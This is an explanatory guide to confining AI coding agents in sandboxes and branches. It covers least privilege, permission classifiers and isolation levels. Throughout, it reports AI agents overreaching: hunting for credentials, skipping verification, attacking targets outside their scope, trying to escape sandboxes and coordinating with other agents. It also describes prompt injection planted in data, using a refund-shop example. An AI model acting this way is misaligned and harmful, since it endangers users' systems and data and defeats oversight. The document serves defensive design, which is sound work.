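# Sandboxed drafting of AI-written software: limits on production changes, credentials, model calls and tools

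## What a candidate is, and the four limits on making one

In sandboxed drafting, an AI system writes and tests a program inside a closed execution space, called a *sandbox*, and the program stays there until someone other than its author has checked it. Controls outside the sandbox determine which files, processes and network connections the work inside can reach. The work also sits on a *branch*, a separate line of versions of code or data that leaves the shared line unchanged until somebody merges the two. Programmers used sandboxes and branches long before AI systems wrote code. Besides ordinary programs, AI systems now draft new AI agents and the test environments in which those agents run.

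*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes a small case of both. Valente had OpenAI's coding agent Codex write almost all of Ark, a 1,471-line coding agent for teaching and research. He tested Ark on a ten-task benchmark that ChatGPT generated from his design rules. He reviewed the agent's code and the benchmark himself before relying on either.

A *candidate* is software that an AI system has drafted but nobody has yet accepted for use, and that is waiting for such a review. The *drafting agent* is the AI system that writes the candidate, running commands and tests as it works.

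### How a drafting agent works

A drafting agent consists of a language model and a harness. The model takes in and returns text, and cannot open a file or start a program. The *harness* is the program around the model that sends it text, runs the tool calls it outputs and keeps the record. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, also counts memory, permission boundaries and feedback channels as parts of the harness.

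The model and harness work in a loop, which OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If the model requests a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message, which may take hundreds of calls. Some of these calls edit files, so the main product is often the changed code, and the final message does little more than report that the work is finished.

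Ark's version of the loop takes 18 lines of Python. Its model can request only five actions: listing files, reading a file, searching for text, running the tests, and finishing by submitting a patch, a list of lines to remove and add. Codex gives its model a general shell tool that lets it request almost any command.

A drafting agent has to run the code it has just written, because it is hard to tell whether a program works just by reading it. Fu and colleagues list the ways generated programs fail, including syntax errors, crashes, wrong outputs, missed edge cases and unsafe operations, and conclude that generating code in one pass is not enough. Compilers and tests turn such failures into text that the harness can feed back to the model for another attempt.

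Ark solved eight of Valente's ten tasks. Valente ran each task once, with one model, so the score is only a rough indication. The two failed patches passed every test available to Ark, but hidden tests caught their errors. One task was to reject orders without a customer or products, and Ark's patch raised the wrong kind of error when a customer record lacked an identifier. The other was to rename a function. Ark changed the definition and the visible test but left the old name in another module, which then failed to load.

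The drafting agent must run its code, though passing the available tests is only weak evidence that the code works. Running it is also hazardous, because code that no person has read gets whatever access the computer gives it. A review at the end comes too late to prevent any harm done during the tests.

### Generating, evaluating and deploying

Generating a candidate means writing and revising it. Evaluating it means finding out whether it does its job, preferably with tests the drafting agent could not see. Deploying it means putting it into *production*, the systems and data other people rely on now. *Promotion* is the checked step that moves an accepted candidate into production, and something other than the candidate's author carries it out.

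Generation and evaluation both use tests, so the two are easy to confuse. Valente's benchmark uses visible tests to guide drafting and hidden tests to evaluate the result. Fu and colleagues keep a similar separation for agents that revise a harness. Such an agent observes past runs, diagnoses a fault, proposes a change and evaluates it on held-out tasks. It promotes the change only if it improves results without breaking cases that already worked. Fu and colleagues would require human approval for changes to permissions, network access, credential handling or deployment.

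The agent loop itself does not keep these activities apart. A command that deploys the code is just another tool call, so a harness that passes along every shell command will pass along that one too.

### The refund agent

Suppose an online shop handles its refunds by hand, and its staff ask a drafting agent to write software that takes over the routine cases.

A refund-handling agent is an example of a *candidate agent*, a candidate that is itself an AI agent, made of instructions, code, a tool list and permissions. Its instructions state the refund policy, such as repaying undelivered orders up to £50 and passing everything else to a person. Its code runs the agent's loop. Its tool list includes looking up an order, issuing a refund and messaging the customer. Its permissions list the access it will need, which is to read orders and issue refunds within the limit.

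The other is somewhere to test it. A *candidate environment* is a candidate that serves as a place to run or test software. It consists of a machine recipe, data, network rules and scoring code. The shop's environment has a container recipe (a file from which a computer builds an isolated workspace with the right packages), a few hundred sample orders, an imitation payment service that responds like the real one but moves no money, and a script that scores the refund agent's decisions. The network rules let the refund agent reach only the imitation service.

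An AI system drafted both the agent and its environment, so the environment needs checking too. If the scoring script counts every refund as correct, an agent that refunds everyone gets full marks.

### The four limits

1. A candidate may not change production directly. The drafting agent may write a script that adds a "refunded" column to a copy of the orders database. It may not run that script on the live database, or install the refund agent in the shop's support system.
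2. A candidate may not hold *credentials*, the secrets or tokens that let their holder act on a system. The shop's payment key stays out of the sandbox. The refund agent's permissions can declare a need to issue refunds, but the declaration contains no key.
3. A candidate may not call model providers on its own. The refund agent needs a model to read customers' complaints, so testing it involves calling one. It may not open its own connection to a laboratory's API for the purpose; the request has to pass through a component that the shop controls.
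4. A candidate may not use a tool that nobody has registered, which means that someone has recorded and approved the tool's name, definition, version and permissions. If the drafting agent comes across a currency-conversion service on the internet, it may propose the service for the tool list. Neither it nor the refund agent may call the service yet.

The limits apply to both the drafting agent's commands and the running candidate, since both execute in the same sandbox. The drafting agent can use a model without breaking the rule on model calls, provided that the harness makes those calls from outside the sandbox. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* describes this arrangement, in which the harness handles model calls, approvals, billing and audit logs, while the sandbox holds the files and runs the commands. The guide also describes running the harness inside the sandbox, which is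 convenient for prototypes but no longer separates the two.

Some sources are less strict. OpenAI's guide allows narrow credentials inside the sandbox but keeps them out of prompts, task files and finished work. Fu and colleagues describe three tiers of permission. The first allows reading, the second allows editing and testing inside a sandbox, and the third allows full access, including network connections, credentials and deployment, once a person has approved it. Under the four limits, a person's approval during drafting does not give the candidate a credential or a route into production.

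### Three sources of harm

The drafting agent may make a mistake, overreach in pursuit of the task, or follow instructions that an outsider planted. This division follows Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post based partly on the company's internal log of misbehaviour by its coding agents.

An agent's mistakes are often about the *blast radius*, which is everything a process could change or disclose with the authority it has. An agent might mistake a shared resource for a test resource, or a colleague's branch for its own. At the shop, the drafting agent could mistake the live payment service's address for the imitation's and send its sample refunds to real customers.

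Overreach is harder to spot, since each step looks like competent problem-solving. In one case from Anthropic's log, an agent hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. In another, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent retried it with a flag that skips verification. If the shop's imitation payment service kept crashing, a drafting agent trying to finish the tests might look for the real payment key, even though nobody had asked it to.

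An outsider can influence the agent through *prompt injection*, which is text in a file, page or tool result that an agent wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, the shop might build its sample orders from real ones, and one customer's complaint might include a sentence telling any AI system that reads it to post the customer list to a web address. When the drafting agent reads the sample orders to design its tests, that sentence reaches the model in the same prompt as the staff's request.

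The boundary between mistake and overreach is not sharp. Anthropic classifies as overeagerness a case where an agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which could just as easily be called a mistake. The log also contains only selected cases and doesn't give the total number of sessions, so it shows that these things happen but can't be used to calculate how often.

Anthropic also lists a fourth cause, a misaligned model pursuing a goal of its own, and reported when it published the post that it was not seeing this in practice. This is a developer's statement about its own models at one moment, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily. The four limits do not depend on it, because a search of the sandbox cannot find a payment key that is not there, whatever prompted the search.

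### Least privilege and the reference monitor

The limits follow the principle of *least privilege*, which says that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The first benefit they gave was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. For example, if money goes missing from the shop's account and the sandbox never held the payment key, investigators can start elsewhere.

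"Necessary" is hard to apply here because a drafting agent's job is open-ended, and nobody knows at the outset which files, packages or services it will need. Saltzer and Schroeder have a companion principle that helps, *fail-safe defaults*, which is to start from no access and list what is permitted. They reason that an error in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, so people complain, while an error in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which ordinary use may never reveal. The rule on tools follows this principle by refusing anything nobody has approved.

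Least privilege limits how much access a program gets, and a *reference monitor* enforces that limit. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) described the monitor for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer even though any of them might write a hostile program. Whenever a program tries to reach another program, a piece of data or a device, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that program may do. Anderson required the checking mechanism to be tamper-proof, to always operate, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

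His example of a failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell machine. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write external devices, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so the check did not always operate. The supervisor could not be relied on as the checker either, because it and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and penetration exercises had already succeeded against it.

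Current coding agents can fail in the same way. Ark's standing instructions tell the model to stay within the project folder but don't enforce this. Its file tools do reject any path outside a temporary copy of the project. But when Ark runs the tests, the new code executes as ordinary Python, and none of the safeguards Valente lists would stop it from opening files elsewhere on the machine. Codex's sandbox, as Bolin notes, applies only to its own shell tool, so tools from outside servers must supply their own guardrails. By Anderson's reasoning, any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standard.

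The refund example includes a less obvious form of tampering. The drafting agent writes the test environment's network rules. If those rules also set the boundary of its own sandbox, the agent would be editing the restrictions on itself, so the sandbox needs a separate boundary.

The size requirement counts against using a second AI model as the only barrier. Anthropic uses one to screen its coding agent's riskier actions, and it let through 17% of 52 real cases of overeager behaviour. Anthropic fairly presents this as an improvement on running with no checks, but measuring how often a model misses such cases does not verify it completely.

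A reference monitor checks only whether a request is authorized. If the shop's refund policy is wrong, or the refund agent misapplies it within its permissions, every request will still pass. Anderson's scheme also assumes that the system knows who is making each request and that the hardware works. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. If a design violates one, someone should examine that part closely and either account for the problem or show that it does not matter.

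## The argument for confining the drafting process

The four limits rest on a short argument:

1. Drafting software with an AI agent involves running code that nobody has reviewed.
2. Running code can do whatever its authority allows.
3. Some of what it might do is impossible to undo.
4. Nobody can tell beforehand which run will go wrong.
5. So whoever runs the agent has to limit its authority before the run begins.

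The premises are fairly solid, though most need some qualification. The conclusion is easier to dispute, because it holds only if no alternative would work as well as confinement. People or a second AI model could approve each of the agent's actions, or the agent could become reliable enough to need neither confinement nor approval.

### The premises

A company could avoid the need for confinement by having someone read every version of the code before it runs. This is feasible for a small program, but people use drafting agents largely to avoid that work. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed customers of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, described starting an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left him three sets of proposed changes. Someone would have had to stay up all night to read each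 version before it ran. Reading the agent's code also wouldn't cover the packages by strangers that most programs install. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes often about the security of AI agents, noted that Claude Code's safeguards let an agent install a project's listed packages by default. He wrote this on the day of an attack through one such package, LiteLLM.

A process's authority is the access it actually has, which may be more than anyone intended. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models, working on security exercises, gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four prompts said that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a security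 company's database. A process can therefore gain authority while it runs, so a list of its initial access may understate what it can do.

Whether a coding agent's action can be undone depends on what it affects. Anthropic grades harm by its coding agent from 0 to 10, where 0 might be overwriting a scratch file, 7 deleting rows from a production database, and 10 leaking a company's entire source code. Version control can restore the scratch file, and backups may restore the deleted rows if they were kept out of the agent's reach, but a leak can't be reversed. Coding agents have already deleted live databases at the company PocketOS and on the app-building platform Replit. An agent would hardly need limits if every effect of a run could be rolled back, but making every effect reversible is itself a way of confining the agent.

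The claim that nobody can predict which run will go wrong needs the most care. People can learn, usually after an incident, that some kinds of run are riskier than others, but they can't pick out the bad run in advance. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made 122 runs with seven models on two simulated company networks. Investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Seventeen of the 19 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, but the choice of model was a useful clue only in hindsight. Anthropic admits that its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

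### How the risk grows with the number of runs

A harmful action that is rare in a single run becomes likely over many. Suppose each run has a chance *p* of including one. The run is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and *N* independent runs are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one goes wrong is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If *p*, the chance of a harmful action per run, is 0.1% (a figure assumed for illustration), the chance of at least one harmful action over 1,000 runs is about 63%. Adding a check that misses 17% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's classifier did in its test on real overreach, lowers the chance per run to 0.017% and the chance over 1,000 runs to about 16%.

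| Runs | No check | Check that misses 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 16% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 82% |

These run counts are realistic. One engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck he had started 2,425 Claude Code sessions in the roughly eight months since December. If each session had a 0.1% risk of a harmful action and nothing checked them, he would have had a 91% chance of at least one such action.

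A check makes harmful actions less likely to go through, but over enough runs one eventually will. Confinement limits what that action can reach. If the shop's sandbox holds only sample orders and an imitation payment service, a harmful action can damage only those, no matter how many runs there are, provided that the boundary holds.

The formula assumes that one run going wrong doesn't change the odds for the others. But agent runs often share a model, a prompt and a faulty setup, so their failures cluster. In one incident that Anthropic assessed, four separate runs of the same exercise attacked the same real target.

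In an extreme case of clustering, one in every thousand batches of 1,000 runs has a fault that makes all its runs harmful, and the other batches cause no harm. The chance of any harm in a given batch is then 0.1%, instead of the 63% for independent runs, but a bad batch contains 1,000 harmful actions. The average is still one per batch. The lower frequency is little help to a company that could survive one harmful run but not a thousand at once.

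Agents can also affect each other's runs directly. During the AISI tests, a Mythos 5 agent deliberately left its account login where agents in other runs could find it, and later added instructions for working together. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that agents in an OpenAI evaluation built their own message board. In such cases one failure makes the next more likely, so the formula can understate the danger.

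### Approval by people

An alternative to confinement is to have the agent ask before it does anything risky. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. By August they approved 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if 97% of the commands were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. But users also took steps to avoid being asked. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. About half of active command-line users had written rules letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules covered the Python or Node interpreter, which can carry out almost any command.

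Anthropic tested people's attention more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command didn't run it, since only the text had changed. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

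The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier had allowed. By subtraction, both caught 137 and both missed 110. Requiring a person's approval on top of the classifier's would have cut the misses only from 116 to 110, while interrupting people 1,053 times. Testers also refused less often as a session went on, with the rate falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

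The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no code or customers of their own to lose, so they may have paid less attention than an engineer at work. The comparison counts only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often each side would have stopped a harmless one. Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the study and published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default. Still, these problems would have to be severe to reverse a gap as wide as the one between 143 and 937.

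Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence. The company had a model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users choose their mode, and some choose manual approval for their most dangerous work, which could explain part of the difference. A cloud engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of the classifier's mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure.

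His practice also suggests where human review is worth having. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production. Users who approve nearly every command reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, although many of those rejections presumably have nothing to do with safety. People seem to review better when they have a few substantial decisions to make, which favours one careful review at promotion over hundreds of small ones during drafting.

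### Approval by a classifier

If the classifier outperforms people so easily, it may make the sandbox unnecessary. It is part of what Anthropic calls auto mode, which sorts actions by how much harm they could do. Reading and searching files needs no check, and neither does editing files inside the project folder, since people can review those changes later through version control. The classifier, a second AI model, checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

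The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision, and tool results because prompt injections arrive through them. A quick first pass decides only whether to block. If it flags an action, a second pass reasons about the action. A blocked agent receives the reason and may try another approach, but after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user makes the decisions again.

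By adding the second pass, Anthropic accepted a higher miss rate in exchange for blocking fewer harmless actions. The first pass alone missed 6.6% of real overreaching actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. With both passes, the system blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of overreaching ones. The 17% figure is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up some proposed changes as permission to overwrite the shared history.

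The earlier estimate looks optimistic because it assumed that a harmful run makes only one attempt, while auto mode lets a blocked agent try something else. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of getting through, about 43% of agents that kept trying would succeed, and the chance of harm over 1,000 runs would be 35% instead of 16%. Real attempts are less independent than that, since a classifier that recognizes a deletion once will probably recognize it again, so the chance of harm should be between those two figures.

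Anthropic has improved the classifier since March. After Anthropic strengthened it in response to synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models using auto mode. However, an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any permission checks. The result is therefore strong evidence of the models' own resistance but weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because there were almost no successful attacks left for it to stop.

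Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that the classifier was better than asking people to click all day. But he objected that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an agent from installing something malicious by following a package's innocent-looking setup instructions. He preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. In March he had asked for a sandbox that restricts files and network connections with deterministic rules, which give the same answer every time.

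Less than three weeks later, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode and claimed it worked 80% of the time. This is one researcher's claim about one attack, but it shows why an average miss rate is a poor guide when an attacker is looking for misses. The attacker needs only one method that works and can use it repeatedly.

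Anthropic ran its auto-mode classifier on three of its own four incidents and found that it would have stopped two and mostly failed to block the third. The company believes that none of the four would have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. It also argues that secure infrastructure is only one layer of protection and that a model should behave well when other layers fail. This is a good reason to keep a classifier inside the sandbox, where its misses can do less damage. Gusto does something similar by sending its agents' tool traffic through a proxy with narrow permissions before auto mode makes any decision.

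### Waiting for better models

A more ambitious objection is that the limits compensate for a temporary weakness, and that confining models will be a waste of effort once better ones understand what their users want.

Anthropic's log of overreach is a problem for this view, because the agents in it were rarely short of skill. One uploaded an engineer's access token to a shared computing cluster. Another tried to alter the structure of a production database. Auto mode later blocked an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. It also blocked one that was asked to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control. A third blocked agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of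 processors. More skilled agents could take more actions like these.

Overreach has not fallen steadily as models have advanced. In September 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulation more often than the company's earlier models. A supply-chain attack plants harmful code in software that other people install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra saw an attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still carried out attacks occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often sent a request for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval,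 even when its reasoning described the reply as probably automated.

These percentages come from offensive security work, AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such actions, and a model may behave differently when it suspects a simulation, so they don't apply to ordinary coding. OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company's own test, in which Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. The two models ranked in opposite orders in the two tests, so a shop choosing between them could not safely use either score to predict how the model would behave with the shop's payment system.

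Anthropic's simulations give the objection some support. In one set, models faced a security exercise that they could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. In another, they faced ordinary coding and data tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking out of the sandbox. The table shows the share of runs in which each model took a severely harmful action in the exercise or tried to escape during the coding tasks.

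| Model | Severely harmful action | Escape attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Escape attempts have mostly declined, and Mythos 5.1 made none. But it took severely harmful actions in a third of the security exercises, so good behaviour on one test doesn't guarantee good behaviour on another. These rates probably overstate harmful behaviour in normal use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke it. The newer models also acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

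Clearer instructions may not help a model with this fault. In a follow-up to its July incident, AISI repeatedly edited the account of events given to Mythos 5 to make clear that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reported that the rate of attacks did not fall. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* gives Anthropic's figures for replays of the incident, in which Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time.

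Even a real fall in the rate of misbehaviour might not reduce the total harm. If a model misbehaves a tenth as often and people run it ten times as much, the expected number of harmful actions stays the same. Each action may also do more harm if the model is more capable. In December 2026 AISI described a test on a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of its target in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No security team was watching, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a faulty router helped the models by letting them reach internal services.

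This growing skill also threatens confinement, since a model that can break into a defended network might break out of a sandbox. AISI has warned that sandboxes and monitoring could become less reliable for this reason. The risk calls for a stronger sandbox with less of value inside it, and the payment key should still be kept from the model.

### The costs of confinement

Confinement takes work to set up and maintain. Anthropic, which offers a sandbox for Claude Code, describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. At the shop, a drafting agent that needs a package for handling currencies may have to wait until someone allows the download. If this happens often, staff will be tempted to give the agent full network access, as Claude Code users wrote broad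 rules to avoid its permission prompts.

The lost output is hard to measure. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). This gives some idea of how much interruptions reduce output, but the most enthusiastic users may have adopted auto mode first, and the figure concerns permission prompts, not sandboxes. A sandbox could even save time, since an agent that can do little damage needs fewer interruptions.

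Less realistic tests may be the more serious drawback. The shop's imitation payment service might never time out or reject a valid card, so a refund agent could pass every test in the sandbox and then fail in production. AISI faced the same problem in its July tests and left internet access on so that agents could download tools and work more like human attackers, according to OpenAI's account of the incident. The prompts named the networks in scope but did not say how the agents could use the open internet, an omission AISI later identified as a possible contributing cause. CyberScoop reported that AISI stressed no model had escaped a sandbox, since AISI had allowed the access on purpose.

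AISI ran its December test without internet access, and the test was still informative: it clearly separated the two Astra models from their predecessor. But the network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud identity services that most organizations rely on. According to Help Net Security, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped review the network's security design, cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization. A confined test of the refund agent is limited in a similar way. It can show that the agent follows the refund policy on sample orders, but the shop will have to learn how the agent works with the real payment service after promotion to production, starting with a few small refunds.

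A sandbox is easiest to justify when there are many runs or when the agent could reach something valuable. Someone who runs ten drafts on a spare laptop, with no accounts signed in and nothing worth keeping on the disk, gains little from building one, because the laptop already provides most of the same protection. The shop has more to gain, because it may run hundreds of drafts within reach of a payment account and a customer list, and it can reuse much of the setup from the first draft for the rest.

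## What a sandbox contains and what a branch contains

The shop's drafting agent needs both a sandbox, which restricts what a running process can reach, and a branch, which keeps changes to code or data out of the shared version until somebody merges them.

Suppose the shop uses only a branch. The drafting agent runs on an engineer's laptop and saves its work to a branch for the refund project, which leaves the main code unchanged. But a branch doesn't limit what a process can open or contact, so the agent can still read the engineer's login keys and send them anywhere on the internet. It can also switch to the main branch and edit the code there.

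Now suppose the shop uses only a sandbox. Docker, a company that makes tools for running software in isolation, offers a setup called direct mount, in which the agent runs inside a small virtual machine but can write to the engineer's real project folder. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, the agent's edits appear on the engineer's computer immediately. The agent can't reach the login keys elsewhere on the laptop, but if it deletes the refund policy from the project folder, the engineer's copy is deleted too.

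Docker's clone mode combines the two. The agent works on a private copy inside the virtual machine, which can read the original project folder but not write to it. The engineer fetches the changes and decides whether to merge them. This protects the project from changes, but the agent can still read every file in the original folder, including any `.env` file, where programmers often keep passwords and keys. The shop would have to move such files elsewhere before the agent starts.

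Neither boundary makes the finished code safe. A sandbox limits what the refund agent can do during its tests, but an agent that refunds the wrong customers there will still do so after it leaves. Docker advises people to review files from a sandbox before using them, as they would code from an untrusted contributor.

### Levels of isolation

Sandboxes differ in how much they share with the *host*, the computer they run on. The most important shared part is usually the *kernel*, the core of the operating system. To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a *system call*, which is a request to the kernel. A bug in how the kernel handles these calls may let a hostile program take over the host.

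| Level | Shared with the host | What a failure exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The kernel, and any files the rules permit | A missing rule exposes particular files or the network; a kernel bug exposes the host |
| Container | The kernel and any shared folders | A kernel bug or a careless setting exposes the host and its other containers |
| Intermediate kernel | A small set of filtered kernel calls and any shared folders | A bug in the intermediate kernel exposes those calls; reaching the host usually takes another bug |
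| Small virtual machine | The hardware, the software that runs the virtual machine, and any shared folders | A bug in that software exposes the host; a bug in the guest's own kernel does not by itself |

Operating-system rules are the lightest option. Seatbelt on macOS and Landlock on Linux let the kernel refuse certain requests from a process, while bubblewrap on Linux restricts what the process can see of the machine. The open-source tool nono uses Seatbelt and Landlock, and Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) notes that the tool's limits last for the life of the process. Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent can work within the boundary without asking.

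A container has its own view of files, processes and the network, but its system calls still go to the host's kernel. Code can escape through a kernel bug or a careless setting. For example, if a container can reach the host's Docker control socket, code inside it can start new containers with any level of access. LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI* quotes the founder of an isolation company citing a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 escaped containers about half the time.

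gVisor is an intermediate kernel that sits between the program and the real one. As Docker explains, it intercepts every system call and handles the call itself where it can. When it needs the host, for instance to read from a disk, it passes on a heavily restricted request. Anthropic uses gVisor when Claude runs code in its web chat product. Pillar Security's *Your AI Agent Will Run Untrusted Code* points out the catch, which is that the boundary now depends on gVisor being correct.

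A small virtual machine, or *microVM*, has its own kernel. Slow startup, once a natural reason to avoid virtual machines, is a weak objection for coding agents. Anthropic says Firecracker, a program for running microVMs, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. A drafting agent often waits much longer than that for a single reply from its model.

A virtual machine has a less obvious drawback: it also keeps out the host's security-monitoring software. Anthropic's desktop product Cowork has this problem. As a stopgap, it lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but this doesn't replace live monitoring. A virtual machine is also not necessarily safer than gVisor, because its security depends on the software that runs it and emulates its hardware.

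Isolation can fail. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped an evaluation sandbox and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*. But the weakest point is often something other than the level of isolation. Anthropic reports that the standard components in its own products, including gVisor and the software that runs its virtual machines, have held up, while a network filter it built itself has failed. An agent also keeps every key that someone gave it, even in the strongest virtual machine.

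Geiger (2026), in *Layered sandboxing for AI agents*, argues that no single technology covers the whole threat, and pairs Red Hat's sandboxed containers with NVIDIA's OpenShell. OpenShell uses two Linux features, Landlock to restrict files and seccomp to filter system calls, according to NVIDIA's *What is the best tool for sandboxing an AI coding agent* (2026). The argument for combining controls is sound because a rule against reading a key file and a separate kernel protect against different failures, though Red Hat and NVIDIA each have a product to promote.

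### File rules

When a sandboxed program tries to open a file, the sandbox should:

1. Work out which file the program is really asking for, following any symbolic links (small files that redirect to another location).
2. Check whether the rules permit that operation on that file, since reading, writing and deleting may have different rules.
3. Open the file or return an error.

The sandbox needs to follow links before it checks the name, because otherwise a link inside the project folder can lead to a file outside it. Anthropic ran into this problem when designing Cowork, which lets people share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Hard links, which give one file two names, are harder to handle because there is nothing to follow. Docker warns that in direct-mount mode an agent can change a file outside the project if the project contains a hard link to it.

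NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* arranges the rules in tiers. The top tier is a company-wide list of forbidden files that no user can override. Below that, the agent can freely read and write inside its *workspace*, the folder for the current project, except for configuration files. The company can then permit specific operations outside the workspace, and anything else needs a person's approval each time.

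NVIDIA's example of a specific permission is reading a key for GitLab, a code-hosting service. Allowing this would break the second of the four limits, because the candidate would hold a credential. The shop can use the same tiers but should put every key in the top tier.

Folder rules also don't protect secrets inside the workspace. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* (September 2026) describes a test of four sandboxes on a fake project with API keys in a `.env` file. The company told Claude models to try six kinds of attack, with permission prompts turned off, and none of the sandboxes stopped every attack. On Linux, nono could not block the `.env` file while allowing access to the rest of its folder. TNG's own container avoided this problem by replacing the file with an empty one. The agent wiped that container's entire file system, but the host was unharmed.

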